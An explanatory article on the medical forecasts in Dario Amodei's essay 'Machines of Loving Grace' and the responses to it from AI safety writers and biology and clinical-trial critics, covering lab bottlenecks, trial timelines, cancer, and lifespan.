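# AI safety writers on the medical promises of "Machines of Loving Grace"

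## What "Machines of Loving Grace" promises about medicine

*Machines of Loving Grace* is an essay that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published on his website in October 2024. He predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, enough to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan. The first two of the essay's five main parts are about medicine, one on physical health and one on the brain. The other three are about poverty, government and work.

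Amodei was a biologist before he ran an AI company. His own biography lists a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and a postdoctoral post at Stanford's medical school. He later worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, where he led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He then co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Some of the most detailed responses to the essay came from AI safety writers, who write about how advanced AI could cause catastrophes, including human extinction, and how to prevent them. Many post on LessWrong, a forum that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason better. *Welcome to LessWrong*, its introductory page, traces the forum's interest in AI to Yudkowsky's early writing and to members who decided many years ago that AI would matter enormously for humanity's future. Other safety writers, such as the blogger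 Zvi Mowshowitz, publish mainly on their own sites.

These writers argue about whether the medical forecast is plausible and whether the prospect of cures justifies racing. Racing here means developing more capable AI as fast as possible, before rivals do and before anyone has established that it is safe. The two questions are easy to confuse, and Amodei addresses only the first in his medical chapters.

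### When the 5 to 10 years begin

The forecast starts from the arrival of what Amodei calls "powerful AI", not from 2024. He prefers this term to "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise and loaded with hype. He defines it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. It runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

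Safety writers more often talk about superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires less than that, though millions of fast copies would make the difference less clear. He expects powerful AI to help build still better AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine because other things will limit scientific progress by then. In a footnote, he dismisses the view that his forecast is "pretty tame".

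In 2024, Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or could take much longer. On what he called an aggressive timeline, the medical advances would be complete 7 to 12 years after he wrote, between 2031 and 2036. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay on the risks, he repeated his definition of powerful AI word for word and wrote that it could be one to two years away, or considerably further off. By his account, the 5 to 10 years of medical progress he expected to follow powerful AI had not yet begun.

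### From a few tools to a century of progress

Amodei takes a middle position on how much such an AI would speed up medicine. He doesn't think superior intelligence would transform the world in days, or that it would add very little because data and social habits set the pace. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. For example, hiring more pilots doesn't help an air force that has run out of planes. He applies this idea to the *marginal returns to intelligence*: how much faster a task goes when someone applies more intelligence to it and everything else stays the same.

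Many processes in biology take the same time however intelligent the researcher is. Cell cultures take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and human studies take years or decades. Clean data are scarce because any effect of interest occurs alongside thousands of confounding ones. The body's chemical processes are so interconnected that it is hard to change one predictably. Laws and institutions add further delays once a drug reaches patients. Many biologists conclude that AI can improve their analysis but not the data itself.

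Amodei answers that he has in mind a virtual biologist, not what they are picturing. It would do the whole job, including designing experiments, running them through lab robots or human assistants, and inventing new methods of measurement.

Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, mostly broad tools for measuring or altering living systems, drive more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include CRISPR, a technique for editing genes in living organisms; genome sequencing; mRNA vaccines; CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack a disease; and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining light on it. He estimates that scientists make perhaps one such discovery a year. He thinks the rate could rise at least tenfold with many more talented and creative researchers, and that powerful AI would supply the talent. At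 ten discoveries a year, 5 to 10 years would produce 50 to 100, about as many as human scientists would make in 50 to 100 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century," in which biology and medicine would make all the progress they would have made this century within a few years of the arrival of powerful AI.

The calculation holds only if the rest of biology keeps up with the tools. Amodei says that everything else "mostly follows from them", but he doesn't show it. If the tools account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, a tenfold rise in discoveries speeds up the whole field by a factor of 5.5. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress instead of 100, which would still be extraordinary.

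He gives three reasons for thinking that more intelligence would yield more of these discoveries:

- A tiny number of researchers make them, and often the same people make several. This suggests skill. If discovery were closer to a random search, long experiments would be the more likely bottleneck.
- Scientists could often have made them years earlier. They had known about CRISPR, as part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, and took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.
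- Successful projects are often small and scrappy, or begin as afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity counts for more than money.

He adds that many of the discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so a large number of AI researchers could pursue them at once. He cites AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, as proof of principle in a narrow domain.

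The CRISPR example is the best of these, because the missing ingredient seems to have been someone making the connection. His example of the years in which the scientific community gave mRNA vaccines little support is weaker. A researcher already had the idea and other people delayed it, so more intelligence might not have helped much. AI may already have found one tool of the kind he describes. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported in September that Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may represent a new mechanism for gene editing. A possible mechanism is a long way from a treatment, but Amodei's argument depends on AI making many discoveries of this sort.

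Amodei predicts a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments can only be run so fast. He is "very skeptical" of getting a century of progress in a single year, which would require animal experiments, new microscopes and expensive laboratories all to work on the first attempt. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast a rate. The two positions are consistent if the obstacle is a fixed delay, where researchers need some minimum number of rounds of trial and error, however clever they are, but can pursue many lines of work at once.

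### Clinical trials

A new drug must still go through trials in people, which usually take years. Amodei agrees that bureaucracy is part of the reason, but he attributes much of the delay to the drugs themselves, because most of them barely work. The average cancer drug, he says, extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. (The number of patients a trial needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect, so a drug half as effective needs a trial four times as large.) Regulators then have to make a difficult decision about a drug with a marginal benefit.

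A drug that works very well gets through trials and approval faster. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, though he thinks two months would have been defensible. If AI produces treatments with large effects, he expects each to take about a year from start to finish. Researchers could then work on many treatments at once, with a few attempts at each, within 5 to 10 years. AI might also build animal models, cell models or simulations that predict human responses better, so that fewer trials fail.

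This explains well why trials are large, but less well why they are long, since a strong drug doesn't make a slow disease appear any sooner. Amodei concedes this about aging, which takes decades, and says that work on it will especially need those better models.

### The list of promises

Amodei then guesses at what a compressed century would contain. He attaches a reservation to most of the items.

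| Area | What he expects | What he holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Drug-resistant hospital strains may hold out |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases both down by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it; a safer successor to CRISPR may cure most of it in living people | Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells may come last |
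| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease | Better treatment | He gives no target figure |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most of it, including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and PTSD | Psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities may be harder |
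| Lifespan | About 150 years | Nobody may be able to confirm it within the 5 to 10 years |

He also expects people to gain control over their weight, appearance and reproduction, which he calls "biological freedom".

Amodei bases several of these figures on extending a trend. He writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, so human science was already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. A steady fall of 2% a year does add up to about 87% over a hundred years, but it comes to only 64% over fifty and would take almost 150 years to reach the headline figure of 95%. Amodei seems to hope that highly selective drugs that stop tumors early, and treatments fitted to the genome of each cancer, will make up the difference.

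The boldest prediction is about lifespan. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, and Amodei proposes that a compressed twenty-first would double it again, to 150. He admits that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, and that slowing aging is a different kind of problem. In support, he notes that some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. He thinks research most needs a reliable marker of how fast a person is aging, so that researchers needn't wait decades for a result. Once lifespan reaches 150, he suggests, medicine might reach "escape velocity", adding more than one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes, though he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

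Amodei applies the same argument for tenfold faster progress to neuroscience and names four routes to treating mental illness: new drugs and genetics, tools that measure and adjust individual neurons, ideas about learning that come from AI research, and better behavioral therapy, perhaps with an AI coach. He says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease.

Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within the same 5 to 10 years. He is less sure of this than of the scientific advances, because corruption, weak institutions and distrust of treatment are harder to solve with intelligence than technical problems are.

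### What the forecast takes for granted

Amodei describes his subject as a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right". He calls his predictions guesses and suggests that a group of experts should write a better version. He says that he did not use a rigorous method to make the list of cures, and that it will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

He also assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. He writes that an aligned AI would not break laws or harm people to get results faster, "and if we have an unaligned AI, we're back to talking about risks". A reader who thinks alignment will probably fail can therefore accept the medical argument and still not expect the cures.

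Amodei also explains why Anthropic usually says little about AI's benefits. He argues that market forces will bring many of them anyway, while the risks depend on what people do, so work on the risks makes more difference. He thinks companies that advertise the benefits sound like propagandists, and that it's "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book". He also dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets, and thinks a science-fiction tone makes people take the subject less seriously.

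Amodei has been less reticent since the essay. In a November 2026 video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) noted that in the 2024 essay the period began only once powerful AI existed, and each disease had its own, more qualified goal. Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, reported that three months before the video Amodei had conceded that critics' strongest argument against the AI industry was its unkept promises, including Anthropic's.

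In the biology chapter, Amodei takes the arrival of powerful AI as given and asks what follows. He doesn't argue for racing to build it, count the people who would die if it came five years later, or weigh those deaths against the danger of building it badly. He calls for scaling up quickly in the chapter on government, as part of an "entente" strategy for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. It is possible to accept the medical forecast and still want to go slower, as Amodei did two years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, he repeated that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, and wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards. He then called on AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower rate.

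## Zvi Mowshowitz's review and the LessWrong debate on speed

Several of the safety writers who responded to Amodei in October 2024 thought his medical forecast was too cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #86*, the October 17 issue of his newsletter, called the essay "mostly good" and worked through it chapter by chapter. He wrote his own reactions before reading anyone else's, then printed a selection of other people's reactions with his replies.

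### How much faster medicine could go

Mowshowitz accepts the core of the biology chapter, that AI would do nearly everything a biologist does and that physical lab work would limit its speed. Amodei doubts that anyone could get a century of progress in one year within that limit, but Mowshowitz thinks research "really can go extremely fast". He argues that very capable researchers could run many experiments in parallel and design alternatives that don't trigger today's ethical and regulatory restrictions. They wouldn't have to protect the integrity of the process at every step as scientists do now, and they would be efficient enough to waste some effort in exchange for speed. The society funding the work would also be very rich and would badly want the results.

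Mowshowitz doesn't quantify any of this, and some of his reasons are stronger than others. Amodei already assumes that work will run in parallel, and he thinks the minimum number of slow rounds of trial and error limits progress. Spare resources can help a little, since a lab that can test every plausible next step at once doesn't have to wait to learn which one to take. Quick substitutes for slow experiments would help more, but Mowshowitz doesn't discuss whether biology allows them for a disease that takes twenty years to appear.

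Mowshowitz quotes two people who expect slower progress than Amodei does. The economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of the essay but thinks that human imperfections, laws and institutions will hold progress back more. The essayist T. Greer doubts that new technology can produce economic gains within 5 to 10 years. Mowshowitz answers that most people who say the physical world is slow haven't understood what powerful AI would be. He accuses them of "intelligence denialism", saying they imagine a list of new toys and add up the benefits. He adds that the exact speed matters little in the big picture.

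This may answer Greer but not Cowen, because even a genius has to wait two years if the law requires a two-year trial. Mowshowitz comes close to granting this later in the review, where he writes that society might obstruct its own progress a lot more than Amodei suggests if AI stays only barely powerful and people stay in control.

### Escape velocity

Mowshowitz ranks a doubled lifespan above everything else on Amodei's list combined. One reason is the prospect of escape velocity, when medicine adds to people's remaining years faster than they use them up. If a woman has 20 years left and medicine adds six months every year, her remaining time shrinks by only half a year each year, so she lives another 40 years. If medicine adds nine months a year, she lives 80 more years instead of 40. If it adds more than twelve months a year, her remaining time grows as she gets older.

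Amodei says only that medicine "may" reach escape velocity. Mowshowitz sees "every reason to expect" it if powerful AI arrives and things generally go well, and he presents this as Amodei's view, though it is somewhat stronger. A doubled lifespan doesn't guarantee escape velocity. Raising lifespan from 75 to 150 in ten years would add far more than a year per year, but it could be a one-time gain. Researchers would have to keep extending the lives of people who were by then older than anyone has ever been.

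If medicine does reach escape velocity, Mowshowitz thinks a person will probably live for a very long time on four conditions:

- They are still in reasonable health about ten years after powerful AI arrives.
- Humans generally stay in control, and the benefits are widely shared.
- Society doesn't turn the opportunity down, as it does in *Star Trek*.
- They avoid accidents, murder, war and other early deaths.

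If society shares the benefits less generously, a person will also need money. Mowshowitz doesn't expect a long old age, because people would stay physically and mentally young. He thinks there would be plenty of resources to support them, at least until the population reaches hundreds of billions.

Whether humans will stay in control is the condition most in doubt for a healthy adult today. Mowshowitz's main objection to the essay is that Amodei assumes they will.

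### Assuming the can opener

Mowshowitz uses the phrase "assume a can opener" to describe how Amodei treats alignment. The phrase comes from an old joke about an economist stranded on an island with only canned food, who begins his plan by assuming he has a can opener. Amodei is open about assuming that alignment will be solved, and Mowshowitz doesn't object to this as a thought experiment. But readers can easily forget the assumption and conclude that the world is heading roughly toward the future Amodei describes. Mowshowitz thinks that by default nobody will solve alignment and control.

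He also objects that Amodei never says how developers would keep the AI under control. Without a definite method, the imagined solution can change from page to page, and Mowshowitz worries that Amodei has combined several incompatible ones. He gives no medical example, but Amodei's virtual biologist could serve as one. It carries out the research people give it, but wouldn't break laws or harm anyone to do so. If a drug company told it to skip a safety study, an AI designed to always obey would act differently from one designed to sometimes refuse.

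Amodei's medical forecast also assumes 5 to 10 years in which AI is powerful enough to cure most diseases but doesn't become so much more powerful that it transforms everything else. Mowshowitz would find even five such years very surprising. He notices that the more concrete Amodei becomes, the more the AI resembles a mere tool. If Mowshowitz is right, the forecast could fail even if Amodei is correct about biology, because such a period might never occur.

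Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the same objection in a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted. He compared the essay to a list of the wonderful things people could do if they could shape nuclear explosions at will, such as light shows, extremely precise cutting and planes propelled by small blasts. Nobody knows how to shape them, he wrote, and that is harder than building the bomb. In his analogy, AI companies are building bombs and hoping that one will explode in the shape of an elephant. Habryka expects progress to take longer than Amodei says, but his complaint is that Amodei is "forecasting enormous progress on controlling and aligning AI systems" with no source for it that Habryka can see.

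Mowshowitz thought Habryka's analogy went too far but was relevant. It is too harsh a description of the AI of 2024, which mostly did what people asked. But Habryka was talking about systems powerful enough to deliver the cures, and nobody had such a system to test.

Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI risk, was harsher. He accused Amodei of turning an intractable alignment problem "into almost a footnote" and of distracting readers from the rotten assumption that alignment can happen as quickly as AI's capabilities grow. He called Amodei another Icarus and another Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Mowshowitz found the reaction understandable but excessive.

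The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch defended the essay. He worries about the risks himself, but he thinks that people who build AI need an answer to the question "What future are we fighting for?" and that a positive goal helps them cooperate. He conceded that the essay wasn't the best reading for someone writing laws about AI. He also disputed that controlling AI is an intractable problem, saying he was 97% confident that it is tractable but put a 25% chance on nobody solving it. Mowshowitz thought the 25% reasonable and the 97% absurd, and pointed out that Anthropic itself doesn't claim to be nearly that confident. Critch makes a good case for writing the essay, but his own estimate leaves a 25% chance that there will be no aligned AI to produce the cures it describes.

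### Why AI would stop at genius level

On LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he didn't think the essay was very good as a prediction, because Amodei seemed to him to assume that for 5 to 10 years the world would have a million AIs that were a bit smarter than the smartest people and perhaps 100 times faster. Greenblatt saw no argument for why progress would stop there, since AIs could become radically smarter, faster and more numerous.

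He wished Amodei had started with energy, industry and nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule), because he thinks they determine the rest. With computers a million times as efficient and vastly more energy, people could solve many currently intractable problems by sheer scale. If AI beats top human experts in 2027 and whoever is in control goes as fast as possible, he expects energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries only about ten thousand times the energy people now use, so nearly all of that growth would have to happen in space.

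Another commenter was not convinced by Amodei's footnote on AI that builds better AI, where he expects other obstacles to limit the effect. The commenter argued that AIs would put many times more thought into these obstacles than civilization has ever put into any topic, and questioned how anyone could be confident that they wouldn't find a way around them.

Amodei argues that a few broad tools drive progress in biology by cutting through its complexity. Another commenter in the thread objected that there is no reason such tools should exist only in biology. The commenter suggested that nanotechnology could speed up experiments in general, and thought even humanlike robots could make them at least ten times faster than work that depends on human hands.

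Amodei partly agrees, writing that intelligence is held up at first and then "increasingly routes around" the obstacles, and that the key question is how fast this happens. Both sides expect the bottlenecks to ease, but neither had a way to measure how quickly. In medicine, the pace depends largely on how many experiments a far more intelligent researcher would need.

Commenters were still arguing about this in April 2026, under a LessWrong post called *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*. One held that once people know the laws of physics, which fit on a postcard, experiments are in principle only a way to save computation. Another replied that knowing physics isn't enough to know how biology happens to work. In a further reply, a commenter accepted that no AI would practically solve biology by simulating human bodies from fundamental physics, but still expected AI to need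 far fewer experiments than people do. This last position seems the most plausible. It supports a faster pace than Amodei predicts, though the remaining experiments could still be long.

### Reasons progress might stay tame

In a footnote, Amodei told readers who find his forecast tame to "touch grass", internet slang for spending more time in the real world. He added that a tame scenario is good for society, since the pace he describes is probably close to the limit of what people can absorb without extreme turbulence. One LessWrong commenter was surprised, believing that more than a fifth of Anthropic's first 150 or so employees, and perhaps half, would probably have called the scenario tame.

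Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, replied that he read the footnote as teasing people who find the essay's contents tame, and thought Amodei had nothing against people who think crazier things are possible. He also thought Amodei was predicting that humanity as a whole won't want change to come much faster. Greenblatt objected that this would require unprecedented international coordination to hold back a technology of obvious economic and military value. If Amodei did mean to describe a world that had managed this, Greenblatt thought, the vast majority of readers wouldn't realize it. Another commenter asked how this reading fitted with Amodei's view that powerful market forces drive AI forward.

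Thomas agreed that rivals were unlikely to slow down together while none of them had a large lead. But he thought it reasonably likely that someone would gain such a lead before things became "really insane", and he listed ways in which the next 5 to 10 years could turn out no stranger than the essay:

- The methods that align genius-level AI may not work on much smarter AI, and aligned AIs wouldn't design unaligned successors.
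- The AIs may tell people that the next decisions depend on subtle philosophical questions that nobody has worked out yet.
- A leading power may use AI to secure its dominance and then not want rapid change, because ordinary politicians run it.
- Experiments may just be slow, and zoning rules and mandatory human involvement may slow them further.
- AI may help countries to coordinate and stop racing.
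- AI may improve itself much more slowly if it has to stay aligned, and a world that has already ended many of its moral catastrophes would lose little by being cautious.

Slow experiments and regulation are the only items on Thomas's list that Amodei relies on. The others mostly involve people or AIs choosing to hold back. The list therefore supports Greenblatt's complaint more than it rebuts it, and Thomas said it was fair to criticize the essay for not making its conditions clearer. The list is more favorable to the medical forecast, because if the world stopped making AI smarter once it had Amodei's "country of geniuses", it could still use them to work on cancer.

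Assuming powerful AI of roughly the current kind, Thomas put the chance of far more radical technology within 5 to 10 years at about 30 to 40%. His examples included nanotechnology, self-replicating space probes and Dyson spheres, which are huge structures that collect a star's energy. Otherwise, he thought the essay described fairly well his 80th percentile outcome, one better than about four fifths of those he considered possible.

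After Greenblatt's reply, Thomas decided that his estimate had probably been too low. He raised it to 50 to 60% for mind uploads (human minds copied into software) and a civilization at level 1.5 to 2 on the Kardashev scale, all within a decade of the first powerful AIs. The scale ranks civilizations by energy use, and a level 2 civilization uses the entire output of a star. Greenblatt's ten-billion-fold increase comes to about 1.7 on Carl Sagan's version of the scale. Thomas therefore gave at least even odds to roughly the future Greenblatt had described, which Greenblatt had predicted only for a world going as fast as possible. Amodei thinks uploading is probably more than ten years away even with powerful AI. Thomas's odds were guesses in a comment thread, but he made them while defending Amodei's essay.

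### Prediction or preference

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, also thought AI could do more than Amodei describes. According to Mowshowitz, she read the essay as a lower bound on what would be possible if someone removed the biggest risks. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, quotes her forecast of much faster progress, in which superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of starting to invent things. Epoch AI thinks people who make such forecasts should think harder about what it takes to build a Dyson sphere. Cotra's lower bound depends on removing the biggest risks, so patients can't count on getting even that much.

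Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI forecasting, objected to Amodei's remark that being tame is good for society. He thought it was better to write what is true and likely than to tell a story because society is ready for it. He thought some of the tame predictions, such as those about economic growth, were probably inaccurate, though he didn't accuse Amodei of dishonesty. Another user replied that Amodei was describing a good future, not predicting one. Mowshowitz thought there was a real confusion here. He wrote that it is reasonable to describe how fast things could go without causing harm, but that an author who does so has to be very clear about it, and Amodei seemed to be making a prediction. Amodei does call his claims predictions, and says he means them "earnestly and sincerely".

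Amodei later gave both kinds of reason in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, which a commenter quoted under the post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*. He said that intelligence has diminishing returns because, in biology, "you just have to try things" and either comply with the laws on approving medicines or change them. Later in the interview, he said that an AI with no need to care about people could go to Mars and build its own society, but that there is "a maximum rate" at which AI can improve human society humanely.

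The post suggests a simpler explanation, that Amodei doesn't believe AI far beyond human level would achieve much more. Several Anthropic employees reportedly confirmed that he was less convinced than they were that it would. One commenter suggested separating three possible disagreements: how intelligent AI can become, how much the world resists even very intelligent AI, and whether people could agree to hold it back.

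The last of these matters least for most of the cures. People may well want slower change in their jobs or governments, but few want a cancer drug to arrive later. (Doubling the lifespan might be an exception, since it would disrupt much else.) If powerful AI needs ten years to cure most diseases, the more likely reasons are that experiments take time, recruiting and treating patients is slow, and regulators want to see the results.

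## Critics who expect biology and clinical trials to slow the cures

The most detailed arguments that biology and clinical trials will slow the cures have come mainly from people who work in or write about biology, not from AI safety writers. Niko McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, which publishes essays on biology, replied to Amodei within weeks in *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024). Ruxandra Teslo, who wrote *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to make trials faster and more plentiful.

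Emilia Javorsky, a physician with experience running clinical trials, directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In March 2026 she published *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*. That year Transformer, a publication about AI, ran a similar argument by a writer trained in neuroscience, *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*.

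All four expect AI to help medicine. They doubt that a shortage of intelligence is the main thing holding it back.

### At the lab bench

McCarty writes only about laboratory work, not clinical trials. He thinks slow experiments are probably the greatest bottleneck in biology, because they limit how many ideas researchers can test. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, and human cells divide about once a day. One cell needs thirty doublings to become a billion, which takes *E. coli* ten hours and human cells a month. Most experiments in molecular biology also require cloning DNA, which means copying a stretch of it, pasting it into a loop and inserting the loop into living cells. This takes up to a week.

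Materials cost money too. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per base (one letter of the genetic code) in 2000 to about 10 cents, but since 2020 it has stayed flat or risen. Encoding a protein of 1,000 amino acids takes 3,000 bases, or about $300 of DNA. If an AI designed a million such proteins in an afternoon, making the DNA to test them would cost $300 million.

McCarty also complains that biologists measure cells badly. Most methods show only a small fraction of a cell's molecules, at a single moment. Without running the experiment, nobody can reliably predict whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene. When researchers deleted the gene for an important protein, Akt1, in mice, about 40% died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal.

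Amodei names the same obstacles and answers that AI would run the research and redesign it. McCarty's own remedies suggest that much of it could be redesigned. The salt-marsh bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, which divides every 9.4 minutes, could replace *E. coli* in some work, and researchers might clone genes without living cells. The nonprofit E11 Bio hopes to map every connection in a mouse's brain for under $100 million, a job the Wellcome Trust estimated at $10 billion. McCarty says that improvements like these don't require AI, though it would probably bring them sooner.

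McCarty and Amodei therefore agree that better tools are important, and differ mainly on what comes first. McCarty thinks biologists need better experiments and data before anyone can build an AI that understands cells. This is a good objection to a specialized model that learns biology from data, but a weaker one to Amodei's virtual biologist, which by definition starts out at least as capable as the best human biologists and could work on the tools itself.

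AI would still depend on physical work in the lab. McCarty quotes a story from Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organization FutureHouse, about a project that kept failing in his London lab. His team spent six months finding out that a chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket in a cell culture well and interfering with a reaction. Rodriques concluded that people will stay involved until a lab robot can pick up the dish and notice an oily residue that shouldn't be there.

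A virtual biologist could ask a human assistant to look in the dish, and it might suspect contamination in the first week instead of the sixth month. But the work would then go only as fast as the assistants. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology, which demands many small decisions based on faint signals. Transformer expects it to be years, if not decades, before a robot can handle a wriggling mouse pup. Until then, millions of AI copies could run out of trained technicians, like the air force in Amodei's analogy that runs out of planes.

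A more hopeful reply appeared on LessWrong two months after Amodei's essay. Its writer set alignment aside and assumed that AI wouldn't suddenly and drastically improve itself. The writer expected AI to speed up the design of molecules, plan experiments better than any human, and bring automation into early exploratory research. Better planning answers McCarty most directly, because a lab that picks the right experiment first spends fewer weeks cloning DNA.

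### Data on how people get sick

AlphaFold is the usual example of what AI can do for biology, and Transformer explains why cancer is harder. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a huge, clean collection of protein structures that scientists had built up over decades. DeepMind knew exactly what the system should produce, and scientists already had ways to check the results. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, the treatment could be anything from a pill to a living cell, and no comparable collection of data exists. Old records won't easily supply the missing data, because many are in paper notebooks or on floppy disks, and researchers often didn't write down things that turned out to matter.

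Animals are a poor substitute. By Javorsky's figure, 97% of the treatments that cure mice fail in humans.

Transformer anticipates the reply that a superintelligence would need fewer measurements and could simulate the rest, and answers that no AI can simulate the course of a disease that nobody has fully recorded inside a living body. Part of its case is that scientists can't watch a tumor's cells evolve, because measuring what is in a cell kills it. But such measurements no longer always kill the cell. McCarty describes Live-seq, in which researchers draw a tiny amount of fluid from a living cell and read the RNA in it without killing the cell. Amodei expects AI to invent many tools of this sort.

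Even with perfect tools, following one patient through twenty years of disease takes twenty years. Researchers can avoid some of the wait by studying many people at different stages at once, or by using existing records. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticizes how companies build AI, Javorsky praised the UK Biobank, a project that has followed 500,000 people for about two decades. She said that recent headlines about predicting Alzheimer's ten years early came from applying ordinary machine learning to its data. Powerful AI would start with that data, so some of the waiting has already been done. But researchers can't use the existing data to learn how a new drug would affect the people in the Biobank.

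### One year per drug

A drug might take 12 years to develop, with four in the laboratory and eight in trials and review. (Amodei gives 7 to 8 years as typical for the regulatory pipeline in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026).) If AI eliminated the laboratory time but didn't shorten trials and review, the drug would still take eight years, making the process only 1.5 times as fast. In general, if a share *f* of the time (two thirds in this example) can't be shortened, the speed-up is at most 1/*f*, however intelligent the AI is.

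Developing each drug ten times as fast requires an *f* of 10% or less, which is about 14 months out of 12 years. Amodei predicts roughly one year per drug, which is close to that limit.

A thousand teams working in parallel could produce a thousand drugs, but patients would still wait eight years for the first one. Amodei forecasts total progress, so a large number of drugs would support his forecast even if each took a while, but his deadline of 5 to 10 years is a problem. If each drug took eight years, only those that entered trials in the first two years would arrive in time, and researchers couldn't use the final results of one trial to design the next drug. They would get one or two rounds if each drug took four years, and the "few tries" that Amodei thinks they need if each took one.

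Today's pace is much slower. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, spent years in early trials. If its last large trial and the review after it take another three to four years, that stage alone would limit the speed-up to between three and four times compared with a 12-year timeline. Rentosertib gives a sense of how much would have to change, but it isn't a test of Amodei's forecast, because nobody had powerful AI to design it and it may not be the very strong kind of drug he has in mind.

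Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials would go much faster once AI designs better drugs, and suggested they could take one year. Teslo replies that he has confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can predict unusually well which drugs will work, because rats without ovaries lose bone similarly. Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet these trials typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

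Teslo is right about the chance of success, but Amodei's argument also depends on the size of the effect. By the standard formula for this type of trial, researchers need to record about 330 fractures to show that a drug prevents 30% of them, but only about 16 to show that it prevents 80%. If recording enough fractures took four years for the weaker drug, it could take about four months for the stronger one in the same group of patients. In practice the trial would take longer than that, because the drug needs time to strengthen bone and regulators want to know about late side effects, but the stronger drug would still save years.

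AI would help much less with diseases that take decades to appear, as with aging. Javorsky made this point about Amodei's example of the COVID-19 vaccines in her Center for Humane Technology interview. People infected with COVID show symptoms within 7 to 10 days, while most trials in cancer or Alzheimer's have to follow patients for five or six years. She added that scientists had already worked on mRNA for over a decade, so the nine months of vaccine development were only the end of the process.

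For slow diseases, both sides hope to speed up trials with surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements, such as bone density, that predict how a patient will do later. AI could find promising ones quickly, but someone has to check them against what happened to patients. Transformer calls the problem "a bit circular", since the data to validate a faster trial would have to come from slow ones. Finished trials could supply some of that data, because researchers already know how those patients did. Even so, bone density took 12 years to qualify as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque regulatory process rather than on the science.

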